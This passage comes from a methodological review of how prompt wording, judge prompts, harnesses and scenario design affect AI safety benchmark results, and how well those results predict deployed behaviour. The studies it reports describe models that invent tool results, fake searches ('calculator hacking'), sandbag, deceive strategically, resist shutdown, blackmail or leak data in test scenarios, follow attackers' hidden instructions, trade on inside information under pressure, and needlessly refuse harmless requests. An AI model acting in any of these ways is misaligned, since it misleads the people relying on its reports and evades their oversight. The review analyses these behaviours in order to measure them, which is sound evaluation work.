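| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change closest to Messing's, lowered most models' scores by less than a point or two. The two studies roughly agree on paraphrasing, except on GPT-5. Typos and odd spacing lowered every model's score by several points. With padding, GPT-5 lost almost nothing while the small Llama model lost more than a fifth of its answers, so a wording effect measured on one model can be a poor guide to another.

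The paraphrases may understate the effect of human rewording. GPT-4o wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have tidied the questions into a more standard form that is easier for other models to answer. Real users also combine faults in a single prompt. In a case study of one Qwen model on MMLU, some pairs of changes reduced accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone.

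Answer format can matter more than any of this. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. He excluded the fifth wording because a change of answer format breaks his rule, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of phrasing alone. But an evaluator who used only that wording would have reported a low score, mostly because responses were cut off and not because the models lacked knowledge.

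In *Brittlebench*, most of the variance on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC lies between questions, unlike on MMLU. Romanou and colleagues think that many models now know the MMLU material about equally well, so much of the remaining difference between them is in how well they tolerate messy prompts. If so, wording accounts for a large share of the variance on MMLU partly because the exam is old, and this would not carry over to a harder test.

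Much of the worry about wording goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, separators and the numbering style of listed options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, using models of that time, including LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76.

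The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of formats tried. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the gap across ten formats is about three times the standard deviation, so a gap of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The equivalent figure for Messing's four wordings is about 0.7 points. Newer models may explain some of this difference. Averaging also explains some of it, because Sclar and colleagues measured each task and model separately, whereas Messing averaged over categories and three models, so opposite shifts cancelled.

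Both groups that found large effects also found that the effects differ between models. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B. When one model led by at least two points under one format, switching the format put the other ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The rank correlations are more informative. They were about 0.9 when the change was splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 when it was padding with quotation marks or blank lines. Giving every model the same template therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

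### The judge's instructions in a safety test

Messing also analysed AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech and self-harm. MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes the benchmark, paid his salary for this work. He took four models' responses to 36 prompts and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 prompt-response pairs. Three judge models decided whether each response was safe, using five versions of the judging instructions.

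The results measure how rewording the instructions affects the judges. They don't measure how rewording a harmful request affects a model's willingness to comply, because each pair was fixed before the judging began and no tested model saw a reworded request.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average. Differences between the pairs within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, disagreements between judges about particular pairs for 16.7%, and the wording of the judging instructions for less than 0.5%.

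That last figure understates the effect of wording because it covers only shifts that affect all three judges alike. A separate 12.4% comes from instructions that make one judge stricter and another more lenient. Those shifts partly cancel in Messing's average, which includes 15 combinations of judge and instructions, but many evaluators use just one. Rescaling the components for that case makes the interaction between judge and instructions the largest source of variance, at more than 40%. The phrasing of the instructions therefore matters a good deal when an evaluator uses one judge. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three judges.

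Averaging over more judges, instructions and repetitions soon brings diminishing returns. Messing projects that using three judges and three sets of instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going on to five sets of instructions and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

These results also give little idea of how much safety varies between task types. Hazard categories contributed less than 5%, but the 36 prompts were spread over 12 categories, with about three in each. The judges rated 94% of items as safe, which leaves few failures to compare. The categories also differ only in the subject of the request, since the task is always to reply to a chat message.

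The wording of a judge's task can also improve a test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* scores the same MT-Bench answers with a general rubric, which has a scale from 0 to 5, and with MT-Bench's own template, which has a scale from 1 to 10 and supplies reference answers for some questions. Switching to MT-Bench's template raised the share of score variance due to real differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%, and reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to three. Asking judges to choose between two answers made them agree far more, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

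Adding more model judges and prompts cannot remove an error that every judge makes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Much of the rest was common to the models, whose ratings agreed more with one another than with those of expert human raters.

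### Prompt configurations and harnesses

The tested model's prompt can vary in its overall configuration as well as in the phrasing of one request. *Ask Which, Not How Good* tested 14 models in three prompt configurations each and treated each combination of model and configuration as a separate system. Differences between configurations of the same model accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, 46.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.1% on Arena-Hard, all sets of chat tasks. They accounted for none of the variance on a fourth set, whose items the author had selected because systems scored very differently on them.

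Differences between systems make up only about 4.5% of all the variation in MT-Bench scores. Configurations account for more than half of those differences, or about 2.5% of the total. Someone estimating an average score can therefore largely ignore the configuration, but someone comparing two models needs to consider it, because on MT-Bench it matters at least as much as the model.

Response length may be part of the reason. On the three public sets, judges tended to give longer answers higher scores, and length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. A configuration that makes a model write longer answers would therefore tend to score higher. The selected items set explicit limits on format and length, and on those items length no longer correlated with score. The paper does not test whether this explains why configurations made no difference there. None of the four sets tests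 safety, and on a safety test a longer answer might well receive a worse score.

For agents, the harness has a similar role. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models at the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, under six harnesses. Apart from any advantage that a harness gave to all models, a particular combination of model and harness typically shifted the score by 3.5 percentage points. The official leaderboard calculates its margins of error only from repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. By those margins, four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models clearly differ. When the margins also include the variation between harnesses, they overlap for every pair.

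If a safety finding is meant to hold for a model in several products, evaluators need to test it in several harnesses, whatever they decide about task types and wordings.

### Repeated runs and Bloom's scenario variants

NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the models found chemistry harder than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. Evaluators should therefore measure variation between items, because choosing a mix of "easy" and "hard" items from such labels could give much less variety than intended. Some pairs of models also differed significantly on the fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions.

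Stored responses can hide the variation between runs. In the first repeat runs for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that carried the calls returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of cases, which made the judges appear perfectly consistent. An evaluator who repeats runs to measure noise needs to check that the model generated a new response each time.

Evaluators of harmful behaviour who use Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, must choose between new scenarios and new versions of existing ones. The evaluator specifies a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and one model writes scenarios that might bring it out. Another model plays the user and any tools while the tested model responds. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*).

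Bloom has a diversity setting that fixes what share of the tests are distinct scenarios. With 50 tests and a diversity of 0.2, the tool writes ten scenarios and makes four altered copies of each. With a diversity of 1, it writes 50 scenarios. By the variance formula, differences between scenarios average out over ten cases in the first design and over 50 in the second. If the scores of versions of one scenario had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 50 tests at the lower setting would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

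Gupta and colleagues compared how much scores varied between repeated runs of a scenario and between different versions of it. They ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and separately ran ten scenarios in five versions each. In both tests, scores varied little for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour. They varied most for scenarios with middling averages, where small differences in the conversation could change the outcome.

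The curves have this shape partly because the scale is bounded. On a scale from 1 to 10, a scenario that averages 5.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5, while one that averages 9 can have at most about 2.8. Any source of variation would tend to peak in the middle, so the similar curves do not show that altering a scenario has the same effect as repeating it. To isolate the variation that alterations add, an evaluator would take scenarios with the same average and subtract the variance between repetitions from the variance between versions.

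Repeating a scenario in Bloom also differs from rerunning a fixed prompt, because the model that plays the user writes new messages each time and adapts them to the tested model's answers. In scenarios with several turns, the spread between repetitions therefore combines changes in wording with variation in the tested model's responses. For single-turn tests, evaluators can avoid this by making Bloom use identical text every time.

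Results can depend a good deal on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues tested models they had secretly instructed to behave oddly, including one told to become more and more cheerful. That model scored only about one point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher when other models did. Using fifty diverse scenarios would not have made up for choosing an unsuitable model to play the user.

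To check that the diversity setting works, Gupta and colleagues created six test suites for one behaviour at different levels of diversity. A model that reviewed the suites rated those made at higher levels as more diverse. They did not test which setting better predicts how a model behaves elsewhere. That would require comparing the harm rates from the two designs with results from a second set of scenarios or data from real use.

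### When one wording misleads

Wording can have a small effect on average even when one particular wording has a very large effect. Researchers looked for such a wording using a widely circulated safety prompt that pressures a model to trade on inside information. In an informal online write-up, they describe generating 200 other versions meant to ask for the same thing, some shorter and some longer. They ran the original and each new version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model went along with the trade.

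Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time in every version. One of Meta's Llama 3 models went along with the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published text, but in about 1% of runs on shorter versions. Qwen 3 went along with it in 0% of runs on much shorter versions and about 30% on slightly shorter ones. Both models also had higher rates on other versions about as long as the published text. Llama 2, an older model, was sensitive to length too, but its results on the published text did not stand out from those on other versions of similar length.

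The researchers suspect that the newer models had seen the prompt in their training data, which would make it a special case for those models. They did not establish this, and failing a well-known test would be an odd result of training on it. Alternatively, the much shorter versions may have left out some of the pressure that leads a model to trade. They would then differ from the original in more than wording, and a low rate on them would show that the model resists mild pressure.

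Whatever its cause, the Llama result exposes an assumption in Messing's method, which treats the wordings in a test as interchangeable draws from a larger set. In a simplified, hypothetical version of that result with 201 wordings, the model trades in 85% of runs on the published wording and in 1% on each of the others. The average rate is 1.4%, and 200 of the 201 wordings are within half a percentage point of it, so an evaluator who drew one wording at random would almost certainly get a figure close to the average. But evaluators who reuse the published prompt are not drawing at random, and they would all report 85%.

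Testing a single wording can also understate harm. If developers train a model to refuse a well-known prompt, the published wording might be the only one it refuses, and an evaluator who used that wording would report a harm rate of zero.

It is also unclear how much wording would change a low harm rate. Messing's four MMLU wordings changed accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, which is little for a model that scores 85%. An increase of 1.4 points would more than double a harm rate of 1%. But if wording multiplies the odds of an outcome instead of adding a fixed number of points, the equivalent change would raise a 1% harm rate only to about 1.1%. The MMLU results don't show which of these is closer to the truth for safety tests.

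Testing a few extra wordings takes little effort and protects against the worst mistakes. In the simplified example, an evaluator who ran the published text and nine rewordings would get an average of 9.4%, which is still much too high. But the evaluator would immediately see that something was wrong with the published text, because it gave a result of 85% while the rewordings each gave about 1%. Further rewordings of the same trade add little.

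## Whether safety results agree across tasks and benchmarks

Evaluators need fewer task types if a model that is safe on one kind of task is usually safe on others. The evidence on this conflicts. In one 2026 comparison, four safety benchmarks ranked the same agents in unrelated orders. In another 2026 comparison, models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on nearly all of the 37 behaviours tested.

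### The same requests in three formats

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), an early study that varied both the task and the prompt, tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests in three formats. In open generation, the model replied to the request. In multiple choice, it was told to put harmlessness first and picked the better of two replies, one harmful and one a refusal. In safety judgement, it labelled each of those replies safe or unsafe. Because all three formats used the same requests, differences between requests cannot explain differences in results between formats.

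Mou and colleagues also varied the prompts within each format. For open generation, they wrapped the requests in known attack prompts, which are designed to get past a model's refusals, and then added system prompts (standing instructions that precede the request). For the other two formats, they added worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The table gives the published failure rates, averaged over the 13 models, and shows how much each prompt change altered the models' ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the ranking was reversed.

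| Format and prompt | Average failure rate | Rank correlation with the basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Open generation, plain request | 0.8% | |
| Open generation, attack prompts (basic) | 23.5% | |
| Same, with a system prompt giving the model a role | 13.6% | 0.85 |
| Multiple choice (basic) | 26.5% | |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 30.3% | 0.89 |
| Same, with worked examples | 21.5% | 0.57 |
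| Safety judgement (basic) | 28.6% | |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 36.4% | 0.86 |
| Same, with worked examples | 16.9% | 0.47 |

Changing the format from plain requests to multiple choice or safety judgement raised the failure rate from under 1% to more than 25%, and attack prompts raised it almost as much.

The models' ranking changed more with format than with prompt. The rank correlation was −0.15 between the attack prompts and multiple choice, 0.38 between the attack prompts and safety judgement, and 0.43 between multiple choice and safety judgement. Most prompt changes within a format left the ranking largely intact, although adding worked examples changed it a good deal. These figures are rough, because with 13 models a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. The prompt changes in the table are also fairly drastic. None is a simple rewording, which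 would probably affect the ranking less.

### Whether multiple choice is a task type

Llama 3 8B had the second-lowest failure rate under attack prompts (7.4%) but the highest on multiple choice (66.1%), where it picked the harmful reply more often than random guessing would have (50%). Mou and colleagues think that safety training teaches models to write safe replies without teaching them to recognise unsafe ones.

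Some of the failures are unrelated to harm because the model refused to answer. LLaMA-2-13B failed on 31.6% of the multiple-choice questions, but that figure includes the 13.9% of questions it refused to answer. For the other four models that Mou and colleagues examined this way, refusals accounted for at most 3.6 percentage points of the failure rate.

Multiple choice counts as a task type under the definition used here, because choosing between replies is a different activity from writing one. Its usefulness depends on the deployment. Mou and colleagues point to content moderation, and to agents that draft several answers and select the best. A company that uses a model as a moderator should care about the model's safety judgements. A multiple-choice score is weak evidence about the office agent, which leaks information through the messages it writes.

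The same reason for caution applies to newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety. They classed SG-Bench's multiple-choice questions as a test of refusal, but model rankings on these questions were closer to those on other multiple-choice benchmarks, including reasoning benchmarks, than to those on refusal tests in which models write their own replies. Multiple-choice questions added to an evaluation suite may therefore mostly measure how well models handle that format.

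Agents show a similar gap between judging and acting. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared R-Judge, where a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, with AgentHarm, where the model acts as the agent and receives harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the share of harmless records that a model labelled safe had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with its safety on AgentHarm. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score but labelled only 4% of the harmless records safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything.

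### Four agent benchmarks with unrelated rankings

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks that require the model to take actions. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads while doing another task. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to hit a performance target and records whether it breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to do so. The table shows unsafe rates for five of the models.

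| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the models on each benchmark and adds up each model's ranks. One model did not finish AgentHarm, which left 11. If four benchmarks agreed perfectly, the ranks of the safest model would add up to 4 and those of the least safe to 44. If the benchmarks were unrelated, most of the sums would be fairly close to 24. W expresses the spread of these sums as a share of the largest possible spread:

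W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank sums and their average. W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. Four random orderings would give 0.25 on average, because some models get high or low sums by chance.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94. The p-value means that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time, not that there is a 94% chance the rankings are unrelated.

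With so few models, the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. To be significant at the 5% level, W had to reach about 0.46, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. If the true average were 0.2, W would usually fall below 0.46. Strong agreement is much less compatible with the result, since a true average of 0.6 would give a W of around 0.7.

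Two of the four benchmarks also give little information about how the models rank. Ten of the 11 models had no failures on InjecAgent, so it cannot rank those ten. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 had unsafe rates between 4% and 20%, or two to ten failures in 50 tasks. If a model's true rate were 10%, its measured rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could account for much of the order among the ten models in that range. Such noise lowers W even when the underlying rankings agree.

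Surprisingly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo results as genuine vulnerability in capable agents that obey every instruction. They support this by noting that AgentDojo's separate workspaces, such as banking and travel, rank the models alike. But the workspaces would also agree if the scores were reversed. Nothing in the paper shows that they were, and only a check of the scoring code could settle this. Recalculated from the published rates with a correction for ties, W is 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column would raise it to 0.56, which is statistically significant.

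Wang and colleagues show that such comparisons are unstable with few models. With seven models, they found a rank correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, as noted above. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

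### A general factor across 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, privacy protection, power-seeking and resistance to manipulation. In one scenario, a user asks for help polishing the finances of a business that loses money on every customer, then claims more and more expertise when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

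Petrova and Burden looked for a general factor in a table of each model's average score on each of 37 behaviours. They rescaled the scores so that every behaviour had a variance of 1 across the models, giving a total variance of 37. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the behaviours that varied most from model to model. This first component had a variance of 22.28, or 60.2% of the total, while the second accounted for only 7.8%.

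Chance produces a sizeable first component when there are 24 models and 37 behaviours, so Petrova and Burden ran the same analysis on random data. The first component there stayed below 5.34 in 95% of cases. In the real data it was four times that size, and no later component passed the test. They also cite Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of items measures one thing, which was 0.978. This adds little evidence, because with 37 behaviours alpha would exceed 0.9 even if the average correlation between them were only 0.25.

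A behaviour's loading is its correlation with the component. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.96 and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) had one of 0.23. Only self-preservation had a negative loading, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may be opposed to general alignment, but a correlation of −0.11 across 24 models is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

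The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, whereas Li and colleagues' W of 0.10 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2. This gap is far too wide to be explained by the difference between the two measures.

### Different kinds of failure

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Separate parts of an agent's training could determine whether it helps a malicious user, obeys an attacker's hidden text or breaks rules to hit a target. If so, evaluators should expect low agreement between the four agent benchmarks even if none of them is faulty.

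Some evidence suggests that tests of the same kind of failure rank models similarly even when the settings differ. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which involves tools and several steps, with a chat test in which models replied in writing to forbidden requests under attack prompts. Both measure willingness to help with harm. After adjustment for general knowledge, the rank correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, though the uncertainty was large (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Li and colleagues found the same pattern within AgentDojo, where the rankings from four workspaces agreed closely (Kendall's τ of 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Testing the same kind of failure in a new setting may therefore add little to a ranking of models, although the order can change completely when the test covers a new kind of failure.

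*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found partial agreement among eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three reflected how strict a model is. Stricter models did better on tests of whether they refuse harmful requests and worse on a test of whether they needlessly refuse harmless ones. Another factor, which included a test of truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness. An evaluator who already has several tests of refusing harmful requests would therefore learn more from adding a test of truthfulness or needless refusals than from adding another test of the same kind.

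Benchmark names are a poor guide to which benchmarks overlap. Desai and colleagues found that rank correlations between benchmarks they gave the same label, such as refusal or bias, were often close to zero or negative. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that rankings of 26 small models varied substantially across three general safety suites. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. Adding BBQ to a suite might therefore appear to cover a new risk but mostly measure reasoning again.

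### A shared judge and scenario generator

The general factor could also come partly from how Petrova and Burden built their test. They generated many of the scenarios with the same tools, Bloom and a related auditing program, and used one model to judge all of them. If that judge gives higher scores to a certain style of reply, models with that style will score well on all 37 behaviours, which would be a shared template effect across the whole benchmark.

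Desai and colleagues measured how shared methods affect agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Using a language model as judge in both benchmarks was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than testing the same concept. For bias, two versions of one benchmark covering different groups agreed more than two different benchmarks covering the same group. A result from a single benchmark in another area of safety is consistent with this. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor across many types of harmful request in MultiJail, which makes the same requests in several languages. However, those requests all test refusal, so the factor could reflect that shared concept rather than a shared method.

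Petrova and Burden checked their judge's scores against those of other models and human raters. On about 450 conversations, its scores correlated at 0.77 with those of GPT-5.2 and 0.72 with those of Gemini 3 Pro. On 50 conversations, they correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores. A quirk peculiar to Claude therefore can't account for the whole factor. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that 12 versions of a judge's prompt produced almost the same ranking of six models on HarmBench. If that result carries over, the exact phrasing of the judge's instructions can't account for the whole factor either.

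But the checks don't rule out a preference that several judges share. Claude and the human raters gave similar overall scores, but when a conversation went badly, they seldom identified the same faults. Both could have been responding to a general impression of the reply. Petrova and Burden could test this by having different judges score different behaviours and extracting the factor again. If it shrank a lot, evaluators would do better to spend money on new judges and scenario sources than on new behaviours from the same pipeline.

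### The range of models

Correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. The models Petrova and Burden tested passed between 43% and 90% of scenarios. Behaviours correlate strongly when some models are much worse than others at nearly everything, but the same behaviours can look unrelated among similar models. Halving the models' spread on one behaviour, for instance, would reduce a correlation of 0.54 to about 0.31.

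The narrow range of scores probably contributes to the disagreement, since most of Li and colleagues' models had similar rates on AgentHarm. It can't explain a negative average correlation, although chance could with only 11 models. If range is the main cause, a short suite can tell weak models from strong ones, and evaluators need the extra task types when choosing between several leading models.

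The 24 models came from only nine companies, and models from the same company often share training data and methods. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor may exist because developers who train for one kind of good behaviour tend to train for the others too. If so, a high general score shows that a developer put effort into the behaviours on its list, but it is poor evidence about behaviours nobody trained for. A new task type would be most informative if it tested one of those untrained behaviours.

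### General capability

More capable models may simply be better at understanding what a scenario requires. Petrova and Burden's factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many capability tests, across the 19 models that had one. Capability therefore accounts statistically for about 52% of the variation in the factor. The factor explains 60.2% of the variance in the behaviours, so the part of it unrelated to capability explains roughly 29% of that variance in the behaviours. This is still much more than the 7.8% explained by the next component, so capability is unlikely to fully explain the factor.

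More capable models score higher on some safety tests and lower on others. Wang and colleagues combined models' scores on MMLU and GPQA into a measure of knowledge. Models that scored higher on this measure completed more ordinary customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.60), but were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safety). The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40 models. Desai and colleagues found that scores on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks had strong negative correlations with capability. If a suite combines tests where capability improves scores and tests where it lowers them, the results will show little overall agreement, even if capability drives all of them.

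If an evaluator already has capability scores, another safety test whose scores rise with capability adds little to a ranking of models. Tests are more informative when more capable models do worse on them, or when equally capable models score differently.

### Rankings and pass rates

Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators could save money by using a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for the rest. The general factor supports this for rough rankings, but much less for deciding whether a particular model is safe at a particular task.

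Privacy protection has a loading of 0.81, higher than those of many other behaviours, but knowing a model's general score would reduce the typical error in predicting its privacy score by only about 41%. Correlations also don't show how hard each behaviour is. The models averaged 4.65 out of 5 on refusing harmful content and 2.56 on privacy protection. GPT-4o scored 3.69 overall but 1.67 on privacy protection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall at 4.66, scored 3.36 on attacks that present words as if the model had said them. An evaluator who left out privacy because it correlates with everything else would have ranked the models in much the same order but missed the behaviour on which they did worst.

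## How well test results predict behaviour in deployment

Several benchmarks can give similar results and still predict poorly how a model behaves once people use it. Checking this requires records of real use, which AI companies mostly keep private. A team at OpenAI used its records to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

### Replaying real conversations

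Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The researchers take past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next response. A grading model checks that response for each kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list, and the share of responses that show each kind is the forecast for it. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model to check the forecast. For the office agent, the simulation would mean giving next month's agent the requests that recruiters made last month.

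The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out enterprise accounts, the coding tool Codex, traffic from outside software and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

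They mostly express error as a factor, dividing the larger rate by the smaller. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000 responses, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both wrong by a factor of two. For their statistical tests they used a score that reflects how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of responses that show the misbehaviour among N real ones. Lower scores are better. A forecast that is wrong by a given factor raises the score more for a common behaviour than for a rare one, so common behaviours dominate the average.

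The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The test covers nine of the eleven kinds of harmful content. To forecast rates in real use from failure rates on the test, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour to the logarithms of the results from three earlier models. These forecasts are fragile because each line is fitted to only three points.

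### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the nine kinds of harmful content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not show a change. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

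Its forecasts of the rates themselves were uneven, as this selection for GPT-5.4 shows (all figures are per 100,000 responses):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
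| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy here, because some behaviours are always far more common than others and any sensible forecast will reflect this. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes. About half the forecasts from either method were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

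Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that the simulation would beat the no-change assumption on average score, but it did not (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours determined this result. The simulation did much better on invented tool results and much worse on fabricated facts, and excluding fabricated facts alone would turn the average in its favour. The researchers also predicted that the simulation would beat Challenging Prompts, and it did (p = 0.047), but they do not count this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in that baseline after seeing the outcomes. The only GPT-5.4 forecasts they completed before the model's release did not significantly beat either baseline.

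The simulation's prediction was closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The comparison on those 11 somewhat favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them. Still, developers mostly want warning of changes, and the simulation predicted the tripling of invented tool results almost exactly.

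### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can go wrong because users ask for different things after the release, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 respond to two sets of conversation openings, one from its own period of use and one from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between the two simulated rates comes from changes in what users asked, while any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates on conversations from its own period comes from the environment.

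Differences between the test and deployment environments caused most of the largest errors. If the test environment had matched deployment perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect their sampling software, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed.

Adding more conversations, or new kinds of conversation, to the same faulty environment would not have corrected the forecast for calculator hacking. It would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. At the real rate, 200,000 conversations should contain about 70 cases, but the forecast corresponds to three or four, and chance cannot explain a gap that large.

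Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files, websites and other systems that change over time. The researchers took about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this help. Both models were versions of GPT-5.4, so the second may have missed flaws that a different model would notice.

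### Representative samples and diverse samples

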